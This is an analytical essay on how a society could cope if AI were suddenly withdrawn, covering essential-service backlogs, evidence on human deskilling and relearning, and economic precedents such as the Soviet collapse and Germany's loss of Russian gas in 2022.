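Take an AI-run service that handles 1,000 cases a day, of which 400 are essential. When the AI goes, people can handle 250 a day, and training lets them add 5 a day. They put every essential case ahead of the other 600. Let L be the essential load, F the number of cases people can handle at the start, and g the daily increase. Then

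days until capacity meets the load = (L − F) / g

largest backlog = (L − F)² / 2g

The initial shortfall is 150 cases a day. People catch up with the daily load on day 30, when 2,250 essential cases are waiting. If they keep adding capacity at the same rate, they clear the backlog by about day 60.

The reserve here is the number of essential cases that can wait without serious harm. With a reserve of 3,000, the service contracts, dropping most of its ordinary work and handling the essential cases late. A reserve of 1,000 runs out on day 8, when people can handle about 290 cases a day, leaving more than 100 a day unhandled. Whether that is a collapse depends on what the cases are and whether the failure spreads to other services. For example, missing a hundred dialysis sessions would soon kill people, while issuing a hundred passports late would be a nuisance.

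Small changes in the starting figures make a large difference:

| Essential cases people can handle at the start | Cases added per day | Days until capacity meets the load | Largest backlog |
|---|---|---|---|
| 350 | 5 | 10 | 250 |
| 250 | 5 | 30 | 2,250 |
| 250 | 2 | 75 | 5,625 |
| 100 | 5 | 60 | 9,000 |

Doubling the initial shortfall quadruples the backlog, while doubling the speed of training only halves it. That favours keeping some people in practice over planning to train them in an emergency. Neither formula includes the 1,000 cases that the AI used to handle. If the service had been handling 100,000, the outcome would be the same as long as 400 were essential and people could tell which ones.

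A country would have to run this test separately for each essential function, because stored food can't make up for a lack of water. The reserves also differ greatly. A hospital can postpone many hip operations for months but must treat a heart attack immediately.

A reserve only delays a shortage. The world's food stocks usually last four to seven months, according to Moersdorf and colleagues. If food production fell by 30% in the first year after industry stopped and by 45% after that, the stocks would fill the gap for about 13 to 20 months, assuming people kept eating as they do now and shared everything equally. The stocks would last longer if people ate the grain that now goes to animals, but they would still run out unless farmers raised production again. Withdrawing AI should be easier to survive than losing industry, provided the fertiliser plants keep running, because people could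 go on adding capacity while they lived on their stocks.

### What figures from late 2026 can tell us

Most published figures on dependence measure how much AI does, which is not one of the quantities in the test. For example, LeMagIT's *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (October 2026) reported that Anthropic's AI model, Claude, wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September, according to the filing Anthropic made ahead of its stock market listing.

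Two imaginary companies could both report that AI writes 90% of their code changes, yet differ greatly in how much they could produce without it. At the first, programmers still write 100 changes a day, as they did before AI, and AI writes another 900. The second also made 100 changes a day before AI and still does, but it has dismissed most of its programmers, and those who remain write only 10 of them. If both lost their AI, the first could still write as much code as it did before AI, while the second could write only a tenth as much.

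The first company could still get into trouble, because it now has far more code to look after. Suppose its software develops 30 urgent faults a day. Its programmers could fix 100 a day in code they had written themselves. If unfamiliar code makes each repair take five times as long, they can fix only 20 a day, and the backlog grows by 10 a day. The AI's share of new code is therefore a poor measure of this risk. The useful figures would be how many urgent repairs the company needs, how many its staff can make unaided and how long the others can wait. The company could get a first estimate by having its programmers handle a week of real faults without AI.

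Little of this code would count towards a country's essential load in any case. Working software usually keeps working for a while without new features. But repairs to the programs that hospitals, banks and power companies rely on can't wait, especially when attackers have found a way in.

A low AI share can be just as misleading. An AI that does 1% of a hospital's work might be the only way to operate the robot that dispenses its drugs. Another hospital might use AI for nearly all its paperwork and still have clerks who could take over the next morning.

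Surveys of businesses have the same limitation. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026), a paper for the research organisation RAND, cites a survey by the consultancy Deloitte in which almost a quarter of companies made at least moderate use of AI agents, which are AI systems that can take actions on their own. Only one company in five had a mature system for governing agents. The survey covered only companies that already used AI, so the share of all businesses using agents this much is probably lower. It also doesn't show what the companies could do if their agents stopped.

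Jackson makes a more useful point for this test when he argues, drawing on the sociologist Charles Perrow, that failures are hardest to handle in closely connected systems with little spare time or capacity. AI could easily reduce that slack. If it predicts demand well enough for a supermarket to keep one day's food instead of four, the supermarket saves money but loses three-quarters of its reserve. Yet its fallback capacity could look just as good as before.

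Competition may discourage companies from keeping either. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, describes Anthropic's core plan as using AI to build better AI, and reports its claim that it will lose to rivals if it fails. A company that expects this has little reason to pay engineers to practise working without AI.

Most countries could probably still supply food, water and power without AI in late 2026, because they did so a few years earlier with almost as many people and much of the same equipment. This inference will get weaker every year as companies replace equipment and experienced staff retire. In a test today, the estimate most likely to be wrong is how fast people could add capacity, because that depends on how much of the work they still remember and who is left to teach it.

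## Estimating which skills people would still have

People might fail at a job without AI for several reasons. One radiologist may have forgotten how to read a scan, a younger one may never have learned, and a third may know how but be out of the habit of concentrating. The third could be back to normal within days, while the younger one would need years of training. Most studies of deskilling, meaning the loss of skill through reliance on technology, measure how badly people do without AI but can't show which of these is the reason.

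### Experienced workers

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. In late 2021 the centres introduced an AI for spotting growths, which they used only on some days. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of examinations in the three months before the AI was introduced, and in 22.4% of the examinations they did without it in the three months after.

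Chance alone is unlikely to explain the fall, but more had changed than the doctors' habits. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists and did nearly twice as many examinations. Busy doctors may have looked less carefully, and nobody recorded how long they spent looking. They also found as many advanced adenomas per examination as before, which *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes as hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill. Even with AI, they found adenomas in only 25.3% of examinations, less often than they had without it before the fall. That difference could be chance, but we would expect it if the patients or the workload had changed.

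*Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) recommends introducing AI to teams in random order, measuring their skill beforehand, and testing them at intervals without AI. A before-and-after comparison can't settle which skills people would still have.

The Polish doctors also still had AI on other days. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) came closer to studying a withdrawal of AI. It followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period of using AI, and counted how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

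| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group did significantly worse after the AI was taken away. The result for experienced doctors is compatible with a fall to about 23%, so it doesn't rule out a moderate loss. The AI had not measurably helped these doctors, so they may never have relied on it much. The inexperienced doctors did rely on it, but they were also gaining experience throughout the study, which could have hidden a loss. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect may be temporary and disappear once doctors stop using AI altogether.

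These doctors had used AI for months, whereas a society might use it for decades. Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* describes a 2018 study of accountants who had relied on automated software, though not AI, for more than ten years. When they lost the software, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. One group can't show how common this is, only that people can forget ordinary office work as well as rare and difficult procedures.

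In an older study, from 2014, the psychologist Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with some of the automation turned off. The pilots' hand-flying was rusty but mostly intact. They had more trouble keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display and recognising instrument failures. Casner's team had no earlier scores for comparison, so the test shows which skills were weak but not how much each had declined. The result suggests that an operator who has watched an automated system for years may remember how to turn a valve but not how to decide which valve to turn.

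Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, reviewed the medical evidence and concluded that it does not establish how large or lasting the harm from relying on AI is. The same seems true of the evidence in other professions. Surveys don't establish this either. *Technical Debt Risks in AI-Assisted Software Development* (2026) surveyed software practitioners, 64.2% of whom named skill degradation as a challenge, but it did not test their skills.

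### People who never learned

The evidence that AI can stop people from learning is stronger, because researchers can randomly assign learners to use it. In an experiment by Hamsa Bastani and colleagues, nearly 1,000 high-school students practised mathematics with or without GPT-4. According to *When AI performs, what remains?* (2026), students with unrestricted access got 48% better practice grades than those without, but scored 17% lower in an exam taken without AI. A version of GPT-4 designed to support learning largely removed the harm.

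The 17% measures how much less these students had learned than their classmates, so they hadn't necessarily forgotten anything. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) describes a longer study with a similar result. Strömberg and colleagues followed 26,811 Chinese secondary students over 30 months and estimated that adopting AI raised their homework scores but lowered their closed-book exam scores. The students weren't randomly assigned to use AI, so those who adopted it may have differed in other ways.

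Programmers show a similar pattern. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 of them to complete two tasks with a software library they had never used. Half could ask an AI for help. The AI group did not finish significantly faster, and scored 17% lower on a quiz afterwards. The gap was largest for questions about finding errors, a skill people would need to maintain software after losing AI. Participants who used AI only to explain concepts scored 65% on average, compared with 39% for those who had it write all their code. These groups had just seven and four members, who had chosen their own approach, so the comparison is only suggestive.

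In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), students who used AI wrote better code but remembered less of it. Immediately afterwards, they scored 0.41 out of 1 on recall, compared with 0.53 for students without AI. Two days later, the scores were 0.39 and 0.52. The gap hardly changed, so most of it had arisen while the students were writing the code.

People who lose access to AI may do badly partly because they try less hard, which would make them look less skilled than they are. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) gave online volunteers a series of fraction problems. Half of them had AI until it was removed without warning for the last three problems. In the first experiment, this group solved 57% of those three problems, and the others solved 74%. But the researchers had excluded people who did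 badly earlier, and weak participants with AI could avoid exclusion by copying its answers. After the researchers fixed this in a second experiment, the scores were 71% for those who had used AI and 77% for the others.

People don't forget fractions in fifteen minutes, so the remaining gap probably reflects less practice during the session and less willingness to keep trying. The volunteers received the same pay whatever they answered and could skip any problem. A nurse calculating a dose in an emergency would have a much better reason to persist, so the loss of persistence might matter little if AI were really withdrawn.

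AI can also leave people better at working alone. *When AI performs, what remains?* notes that customer-support agents kept part of their productivity gains when their AI went down. In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026), people who had used AI to investigate a business problem did no worse on unaided follow-up questions, and the less educated did slightly better. The questions were about the task they had just finished, so the results don't show whether they could have solved a new problem. In *Artificial intelligence-based expert trajectory guidance*, trainee surgeons who had followed an AI's guidance while practising stitches stayed ahead of other trainees when they worked without it. The AI had shown them where to move the needle, but they had done the stitching themselves. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) similarly found that,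 with logic puzzles, how well people later did alone depended more on how much they had reasoned for themselves than on how often they had asked for help.

If this pattern holds at work, experienced staff would forget slowly, so a country could keep most of its unaided skill for some years after adopting AI and then lose it as those staff retired. A water company that had trained every new engineer with AI for 20 years might have engineers who had never run a plant without it. Testing only the company's older staff would overstate how much unaided skill it had left.

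### How groups lose techniques

A technique can disappear from a whole group even if nobody forgets it. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich proposed an explanation in *Demography and Cultural Evolution* (2004). In Henrich's model, everybody in a new generation tries to copy the most skilled person in the previous one. Most copies fall short by about *a*, but they vary by an amount *b*, so an occasional learner surpasses the model. A group of N learners is more likely to contain such a person if it is large:

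change in average skill per generation = −a + b(0.577 + ln N)

Skill holds steady when N is e^(a/b − 0.577). If a is seven times b, the group needs about 600 people to maintain its skill. If the technique is harder to copy and a is nine times b, the group needs about 4,500. A shrinking group would therefore gradually lose its difficult techniques while keeping its simple ones.

Henrich applied this to Tasmania, which rising seas cut off from the Australian mainland more than 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, about 4,000 people lived there, and they had far fewer kinds of tools than people on the mainland. They also no longer made bone tools or caught fish. Henrich argued that the population had become too small to maintain the more difficult skills.

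Krist Vaesen and colleagues rejected this explanation in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity* (2016). They argued that the effect of population size in Henrich's model depends on how people choose whom to copy, and that people in small societies often learn from their parents instead of seeking out the best practitioner. They also found no consistent link between larger populations and more complex tools, either among recent hunter-gatherers or in the archaeological record. The Tasmanians may have given up fishing because getting other food was a better use of their time. These objections make Henrich's formula too doubtful to predict how many people a country needs to keep a skill.

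The idea could still matter for AI, because it depends on how many people practise a technique. A country of 50 million might have only 200 people who can restart a power grid by hand. If AI takes over the work and that number falls to ten, retirements could soon leave nobody for learners to copy. Engineers do have manuals and training colleges, which Henrich's learners lacked, so the loss would depend on how much of the skill those can preserve.

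Tacit knowledge is what people know how to do but have not written down, and perhaps can't. For *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi interviewed American weapons designers and concluded that designing a bomb takes judgement that people acquire by working with experienced designers. If design stopped for long enough, that judgement would disappear as designers retired, and a later generation would have to reinvent part of it even if they had the documents.

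They supported this with the history of other countries' bombs. The Soviet Union had a spy's description of the American design but did not test its own bomb until 1949. Britain did not test one until 1952, although some of its scientists had worked on the American project. These delays overstate the importance of tacit knowledge, because both countries also had to build plants to produce plutonium, and both still succeeded within a few years. Losing experienced practitioners seems to make relearning slow and expensive, but knowing that something is possible and having a partial description of how to do it still saves a great deal of time.

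### A model of sudden loss

Park and colleagues go further and argue that a society could lose its skills suddenly and almost for good. They call the idea that better AI can leave people less able the "enrichment paradox". Besides the equation for human ability H, which balances learning at rate α against forgetting at rate β, their model has one for D, the share of tasks that people delegate:

dD/dt = γ(K − H)D(1 − D) + δD²(1 − D)

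K is the AI's capability relative to an expert's. People delegate more when the AI is better than they are and when other people delegate. The parameter γ sets the strength of the first effect, and δ sets the strength of the second.

The claimed threshold, at a K of about 0.85, depends heavily on people's initial ability and how much they delegate at the start. Park and colleagues set both γ and δ to 0.5, so delegation rises whenever K − H + D is above zero. Their simulated people start with an ability of 0.8 and delegate a tenth of their tasks. When K is 0.90, the sum is 0.90 − 0.80 + 0.10 = 0.20, so they delegate more and their skills decline. If they instead started with an ability of 0.95 and delegated 2% of their tasks, the sum for the same AI would be −0.03, so they would delegate less and keep their skills.

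The equations alone have no tipping point at 0.85. The state in which people keep all their ability and delegate nothing stays stable until K reaches 1. The threshold appears in simulations that add random variation, which pushes some people into dependence earlier. Park and colleagues accept that the threshold is a hypothesis derived from the model and that nobody has observed it.

The benefit of practice is also smaller than it sounds. People who did a fifth of tasks unaided had a 92% advantage, but they ended at 0.305 instead of 0.159. They had started at 0.8, so they still lost more than 60% of their ability. Even doing 40% of tasks unaided left them at 0.528. If the model were right, one day a week without AI would be far from enough to preserve a workforce's skills.

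We have little reason to trust these exact figures, because the forgetting rates behind the model come from studies that mostly didn't measure forgetting. Park and colleagues treat the 17% gap between Bastani's groups as ability that students lost, but it was mostly ability they had never gained. For pilots, they treat a 38% failure rate on a test as a 38% loss of ability. But if the pass mark is 70 and every pilot slips from 72 to 69, all of them fail after losing about 4% of their score. For endoscopists, they use the Polish result, which implies a forgetting rate of 0.02 a week. At that rate, a year of using AI would reduce the doctors' ability by about 65%. The Norwegian doctors showed nothing like this after several months, though shorter exposure and time to recover might explain part of the difference.

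### Whether people could learn again

Park and colleagues write that a society that delegated for a decade would need centuries of practice to recover. Part of the reason is that the model lets people go on delegating to an AI that no longer exists. Removing the AI makes K zero, and the equation for delegation becomes

dD/dt = D(1 − D)(δD − γH)

When γ and δ are equal, delegation keeps rising as long as D is larger than H. A population that has lost most of its skill and delegates nearly everything therefore keeps delegating, because people copy one another. But people can't delegate to an AI that has been switched off, though they might keep hoping it will return.

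A more realistic calculation sets D to zero from the moment of withdrawal. Starting with no ability at all, the time people need to reach ability H is then

t = ln[(H + ε) / (ε(1 − H))] / (α(1 + ε))

If ε, the amount a complete beginner can learn from teaching, is at its baseline of 0.01, reaching half of full ability takes about 4.6/α steps, where α is the learning rate. At the simulations' learning rate of 0.05, that is 92 steps. Park and colleagues give about 2,000 steps in their supplement. Their figure is 1/(αε), which is calculated as if learning stayed as slow as it is at the very start. Elsewhere in the same paper, they give a recovery time of 78.

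The recovery time in years depends on α. The fit to school mathematics scores gave an α of 0.013 and a forgetting rate, β, of 0.004, which would make the recovery time about 350 units. Park and colleagues don't say what the unit is, but a year is much more plausible than a month. Over the 19 years from 2003 to 2022, full delegation would remove about 7% of ability if the unit is a year, and about 60% if it is a month. The average score across the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, fell by 5.6%.

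The same fit that would seem to support the claim about centuries also makes forgetting extremely slow. A decade of full delegation would remove only about 4% of people's ability, which a population that started at 0.8 would regain in about 14 years. Getting a sudden loss followed by a recovery lasting centuries requires combining a fast forgetting rate from one setting with a slow learning rate from another.

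The fitted learning rate also cannot describe how individuals learn. On the model's scale, the average 15-year-old in 2003 had a mathematical ability of 0.64. If children start from nothing at age five and reach that level in ten years, α must be about 0.5 a year. At the fitted rate of 0.013, they would take almost 400 years. The fit used changes in national averages between successive groups of 15-year-olds, which are very weak evidence of how quickly a person can learn.

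| Learning rate | Where it comes from | From no ability to half | From an ability of 0.16 to half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.013 a year | National school scores | About 350 years | About 120 years |
| 0.05 a step | The simulations | 92 steps | 32 steps |
| 0.5 a year | Children learning mathematics | 9 years | 3 years |

The last column starts from roughly the ability people still had in the simulations with an AI of 0.90, where they had not forgotten everything. Three years is a more believable recovery time than 120, but still only an illustration. Adults retraining for one job might need months, because they can already read, calculate and follow instructions. Learning to run a complicated chemical plant safely could take longer, particularly if beginners can't practise without endangering people.

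None of the studies of doctors, students and programmers measured how long people took to regain a skill after losing it. That is the most serious gap in the evidence, because losing a skill is much less dangerous if people can regain it in six weeks than if they need three years.

Recovery also depends on whether anyone is left to teach. Park and colleagues represent teaching with a parameter, ε, and try values up to 0.25. With a learning rate of 0.5, people with no ability take nine years to reach half ability if ε is 0.01, and about three if it is 0.25. MacKenzie and Spinardi's work suggests that manuals alone would not speed up learning this much. A retired operator who still remembers how to run a plant might save its new staff years of learning, but only if the AI is withdrawn while that operator is alive and willing to come back.

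## Judging whether the loss shrinks the economy or breaks it

Even if every operator could eventually relearn the job, the economy might break while they were learning, because each business relies on others that would also be struggling. Whether it breaks depends on what each part can do alone and how easily people can find substitutes for what they have lost.

### What an economy falls back to

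In *The Architecture of Complexity*, the social scientist Herbert Simon (1962) compared two imaginary watchmakers, Tempus and Hora, who make watches with 1,000 parts. Tempus's unfinished watch falls apart whenever he puts it down to answer the telephone. Hora builds stable units of ten parts, joins ten of these into a larger unit, and joins ten larger units into a watch, so he loses a few parts at most when he is interrupted. If each part added carries a 1% chance of interruption, Tempus takes about 4,000 times as long per watch as Hora by Simon's estimate, or about 2,000 times by an exact calculation.

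Simon mainly wanted to explain why complex systems form faster from stable parts, but the same idea applies when they break up. When Alexander the Great died, for example, his empire split into some of the large states that had composed it. Simon called this application to history a "fancy" and left historians to decide whether it was useful, so it helps frame the question but isn't evidence about the answer.

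An AI-run economy could either shrink or break if it lost AI. A water company can return to manual operation if it added AI to pumps that its staff already ran by hand, but not if it built a new plant without manual controls. Whole regions can also lose their fallback, as when a town's last independent bakery closes.

Simon also described systems as "nearly decomposable" when the connections inside each part are much stronger than those between parts. In a building with well-insulated rooms, the temperature evens out within each room in hours but between rooms in days, so for a while each room behaves almost as if the others didn't exist. Simon thought economies mostly work like this, because each industry depends heavily on only a few others, although consumers are connected to nearly all of them.

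AI might make economies less decomposable, because a system that reschedules deliveries between a thousand companies every minute would connect them much more tightly than monthly contracts do. It could also make economies more decomposable by making small local factories profitable. But even if an economy's parts were well separated, withdrawing AI could damage all of them at once, because AI might be doing essential work at every level. Alexander's death, by contrast, removed the top layer of his empire's government and left the lower layers in place.

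### A formula for the loss of output

The elasticity of substitution, σ, is higher the more easily one input can replace another. At zero, two inputs are like left and right shoes, and extra units of one are useless without the other. Let w be AI's weight in production, which is its share of spending on inputs before the withdrawal, and let a be the fraction of the AI that remains. If nothing else changes, the fraction of output that remains is

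[w·a^r + (1 − w)]^(1/r), where r = (σ − 1)/σ.

When σ is 1, this simplifies to a^w. Suppose AI has a weight of 0.3 and the society loses 90% of it, so a is 0.1. With an elasticity of 0.5, r is −1. The bracket is then 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 = 3.7, and output falls to 1/3.7, or 27% of its old level.

| Elasticity of substitution | Output left after losing 90% of AI |
|---|---|
| 2 | 63% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 27% |
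| 0.2 | 14% |
| Close to 0 | 10% |

So the same loss could leave a society with most of its output or hardly any. If keeping people fed, treated and safe took 25% of the old output, the society could manage at an elasticity of 0.5 but not at 0.2. Even at 0.5, it would have to devote nearly all its remaining output to those needs. The formula assumes a single product, so it can't show whether the society would manage to do that.

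The formula is also unreliable if a society loses all its AI. At any elasticity of 1 or below, it predicts that output falls to zero. That can't be right for a society that still has its older equipment and skills, because people produced a great deal before they had AI. The formula describes methods of production built around AI, and people could return to older ones. In a complete withdrawal, whether those older methods still exist matters more than the elasticity.

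Elasticities rise with time, which economists call the Le Chatelier principle. Moll, Schularick and Zachmann (2023), in *The Power of Substitution*, give the example of a glass furnace that burns gas. Switching it to oil overnight is probably impossible, but German manufacturers have made the switch when they had enough time. A hospital that lost its AI scheduler would be cancelling operations the same day. Within weeks, clerks might be doing the scheduling with spreadsheets, and within a year the hospital might have installed ordinary scheduling software.

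Suppose the elasticity is 0.2 in the first weeks, 0.5 after three months and 1 after a year. Output would fall to 14%, recover to 27% and then reach 50%, all with the AI still off. A society that needed 25% would have to live on its reserve for nearly three months. These elasticities are invented, but they show why a society that could get through its second year without AI might not survive the first month.

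The elasticity for a whole economy is also higher than for a single business. A factory that can't make bottles without gas has an elasticity of zero, but its customers can buy bottles from another country or switch to cartons. Moll and colleagues cite a 1955 proof by the economist Hendrik Houthakker that companies with no flexibility can add up to an economy with an elasticity of 1. But customers can only switch if some suppliers work differently from the rest. They couldn't switch to another bottle factory if all of them, foreign and domestic, relied on the same AI.

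### How the Soviet economy came apart

The formula assumes that people go on cooperating smoothly with whatever they have left. In the former Soviet Union they often didn't after central planning ended, although the factories and workers were still there. In ten of the fifteen successor countries, official output in 1996 was less than half its 1989 level. Part of this was a move into unrecorded business, but even allowing for that, output fell by an estimated 35% between 1989 and 1994. The end of central planning is one of the closest precedents for losing AI, because it mainly removed a system of coordination.

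*Disorganization* (Blanchard and Kremer, 1997) argues that much of the fall in output happened because links between companies broke. Under planning, the state told companies whom to supply, and many knew of only one source for an essential input. When planning ended, companies had to negotiate with each other directly. The paper uses three models to show how these negotiations can fail even when a deal would benefit everyone.

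In one model, a product passes through a chain of n companies and is worthless until it is finished. Nobody can sign a binding contract in advance, and each buyer and seller split the gains from their deal equally. If the finished product is worth 1, the company that sells to the final producer gets 1/2, the one before it gets 1/4, and the company at the start of the chain gets (1/2)^n. With five steps, that is about 0.03, which is all that company can share with its supplier of raw material. If the supplier can earn 0.04 elsewhere, it will sell there instead, and total output will fall from 1 to 0.04. A planner who could force deliveries would have prevented this.

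In another model, a factory needs one input from each of four suppliers and must offer them all the same price, without knowing what each could earn elsewhere. Suppose the factory's output is worth 1 per input and the suppliers' alternatives are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Total output is then always highest when all four supply the factory. But the factory maximises its expected profit by offering 0.8, and the chance that all four accept is 0.8⁴, or 41%. Total output therefore averages only 75% of what it could be, even counting what the suppliers earn elsewhere.

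In the last model, workers have to decide whether to stay before they know what their colleagues will do. If anyone essential leaves, output per worker falls from 1 to 0.2. When the best outside jobs pay very slightly more than 1, expected output is 0.92 with two essential workers and 0.21 with three. If the workers could see one another's decisions first, expected output would be 0.98 with two and 0.97 with three. Nearly all the damage comes from workers not knowing whether their colleagues will stay, so a waterworks that lost its AI might keep its engineers much more easily if each could see that the others were staying.

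The evidence fits the general idea. Blanchard and Kremer found that output fell furthest for goods with the most complex production processes, and that disorganisation mattered more in the former Soviet Union than in Central Europe. *Extending the economics of disorganization* repeated the analysis for Ukraine and Kazakhstan and also found that output fell further where domestic supply chains were longer and more complex. Marin and Schnitzer, in *Disorganization and Financial Collapse*, found the same pattern in a survey of 165 barter deals in Ukraine in 1997.

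It is less clear that failed bargains were the reason. Complex goods such as machinery also lose buyers when a government stops investing, which would produce the same pattern. Ickes (2003), in *Lecture Note on Disorganization*, objects that companies mostly tried to keep their old suppliers, and that their real trouble was finding customers who would pay enough to cover their new costs. He also notes that unsold goods increased as output fell, which a lack of buyers explains more easily than a lack of inputs. Roland and Verdier, in *Transition and the Output Fall*, suggest instead that companies put off investing until they have found a new long-term partner. Ickes doubts this too, because few companies were looking for new partners in the early years.

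Some companies that did look for suppliers found it very difficult. Ickes describes a company director in Voronezh who spent months searching all of Russia for a supplier of one input. He finally heard of one by chance at a party, and it was across the street from his company. If AI did all of a company's purchasing, its managers might know as little about their suppliers as this director did. A list of suppliers saved before the withdrawal would solve this at little expense, provided somebody kept it up to date.

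A market economy that lost its AI would have several protections that the Soviet successor states lacked. Blanchard and Kremer point out that Western companies can usually find another buyer or seller, enforce a contract in court, or rely on a partner to treat them well because it wants their business next year. The last protection works only if both companies expect to keep trading with each other. In the former Soviet Union, everyone expected many state companies to close or change suppliers, so there was little reason to treat them well. Losing AI could have the same effect if people expected it to bankrupt half the country's companies.

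Most of these countries had a severe contraction rather than a collapse, by the definition used here. Deaths rose sharply in Russia, but most people still had food, power and basic government. So an economy can lose a third of its output through disorganisation and still perform its essential functions, at least those that don't depend on the longest supply chains.

### Sudden failure in supply networks

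A country could have enforceable contracts and willing suppliers and still suffer a breakdown if every link in its supply chains became slightly less reliable. Elliott, Golub and Leduc (2022), in *Supply Network Formation and Fragility*, show how this could happen. In their model, every company needs m different inputs and has n possible suppliers for each. Each connection with a supplier works with probability x. A supplier can deliver only if it has obtained its own inputs, so failures pass along the chain. In a very large network, the share of companies able to produce, ρ, satisfies

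ρ = [1 − (1 − xρ)^n]^m.

Here xρ is the chance that a particular supplier delivers, and the expression in square brackets is the chance that at least one of the n suppliers does. The company needs this to happen for all m inputs. If each company needs two inputs, the formula gives the following results:

| Chance that a connection works | Companies producing, with two suppliers per input | Companies producing, with three suppliers per input |
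|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 97% | Nearly 100% |
| 0.85 | 86% | 99% |
| 0.80 | None | 98% |
| 0.70 | None | 90% |
| 0.60 | None | None |

With two suppliers, the sudden drop comes at 0.844. Just above that figure, 79% of companies can produce, and just below it none can. Each failure causes others, and below the threshold nothing stops them from spreading, even though no individual connection is much worse. A third supplier lowers the threshold to about 0.65.

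If AI matched orders, arranged transport and checked quality for most companies, withdrawing it could make every connection between them and their suppliers less reliable on the same day. If reliability fell from 0.95 to 0.80, an economy with three suppliers per input would barely be affected, while one with two could fail. The two economies might have looked equally healthy before AI was withdrawn.

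Elliott and colleagues also give a reason companies might end up near the threshold. Making a connection more reliable costs money, but some of the benefit goes to customers further down the chain, so companies tend to spend too little on it. As profits shrink, competition can push the whole network to the point where a small general shock makes it collapse.

This is a theoretical result, and the model makes breakdown easier than it would be in practice, because a company that lacks an input stops completely and nobody holds stocks or sends scarce goods where they are most needed. The sudden drop also requires long chains. With two suppliers and a reliability of 0.80, 74% of companies five stages from the raw materials can still produce, compared with only 1% of those fourteen stages away. A bakery with a local mill may be two or three stages from a wheat field, while a maker of medical scanners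 could be much further from its raw materials, so if the model is roughly right, scanners would become unavailable long before bread.

### Germany without Russian gas

Germany's loss of Russian gas in 2022 is a real example of a shock that many people expected to cause a chain of failures. Germany had been importing about 55% of its gas from Russia. In March 2022, shortly after Russia invaded Ukraine, Bachmann, Baqaee and colleagues published *What If?*, which estimated that an immediate cut-off would make output in the first year 1–3% lower than it would otherwise have been. The chancellor, Olaf Scholz, called it irresponsible to rely on such mathematical models.

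Industry expected much worse. Martin Brudermüller, chief executive of the chemicals company BASF, asked, "Do we knowingly want to destroy our entire economy?" Studies funded by trade unions and business associations predicted losses of 6% to about 12%. The fear was that glassworks and chemical plants would stop first, then makers of bottles and medicines, then the hospitals that needed them.

Russia reduced gas deliveries in June 2022 and stopped sending gas through its main pipeline to Germany at the end of August. According to Moll and colleagues, German output still grew by almost 2% over 2022. It shrank by 0.4% in the last quarter and then stagnated. Production in energy-intensive industries fell by close to 20%, but other industries declined only slightly, so the expected chain of failures didn't happen.

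The lost Russian gas amounted to 41% of normal consumption between July and March. Extra imports from other countries, mainly Norway and exporters of liquefied gas, replaced 33 of those 41 percentage points. Germans also used 20% less gas and stored some of what they saved. BASF cut production of ammonia, which takes a great deal of gas to make, at its main German site. It made more in its foreign plants, including in the United States, and bought some from other producers, so German farms and factories could still get ammonia.

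We should bear in mind that two of the three reviewers, Moll and Schularick, had helped write the original forecast. Nobody can observe how the German economy would have done with Russian gas, so the outcome doesn't prove that the loss was between 1% and 3%. But it makes a loss of 12% very hard to believe, because that would mean the economy would have grown by about 12% without the cut-off.

In a comment published with the review, the economist James Hamilton argued that Germany adjusted mostly by cutting its gas exports. It had been passing much of its imported gas on to other countries, so although its monthly pipeline imports fell by about 6 billion cubic metres, its net imports fell by only about 2 billion. Hamilton also noted that the simple formula assumes workers and machines stay busy, which rules out a recession. If people lose their jobs and stop buying cars, output can fall much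 further than the missing gas would explain.

The case is still good evidence that companies exaggerate how much they depend on things. BASF said publicly in 2022 that its largest site could keep running on half of its usual maximum gas supply. Tarek Hassan, another commentator on the review, studied what executives at 190 German companies told their investors. Even at the height of the crisis, gas supply accounted for only about 2% of their references to risk. Companies that profit from AI would have a similar reason to warn of ruin if a government proposed to withdraw it.

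But the success of substitution in Germany depended on how much gas it lost. Moll and colleagues show this with the same formula as before, using a weight of 0.01 for gas and an elasticity of 0.05. A 20% cut in gas then reduces output by 2.7%, compared with 20% if the elasticity were zero. If we use the same numbers for a 90% cut, output falls to 13% of its old level. A little flexibility can make up for losing some of a minor input, but not nearly all of it. Withdrawing one company's AI would probably resemble the German case, because customers could buy from its rivals. Withdrawing all large-scale AI would resemble the 90% cut, and there would be no outside supplier to provide more, as Norway did for Germany.

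Moll and colleagues also describe a way to estimate dependence during a shortage. If buyers can't replace an input, they bid up its price, and its share of all spending grows. Gas rose from about 1% of German spending to about 4%, which by their approximation implies a loss of about 1% for a 30% fall in imports. If a government withdrew only some AI, the price of what remained could serve as a similar warning. A twentyfold rise, unlike a modest one, would suggest that users had no alternatives. This wouldn't work after a complete withdrawal, because there would be no AI left to price.

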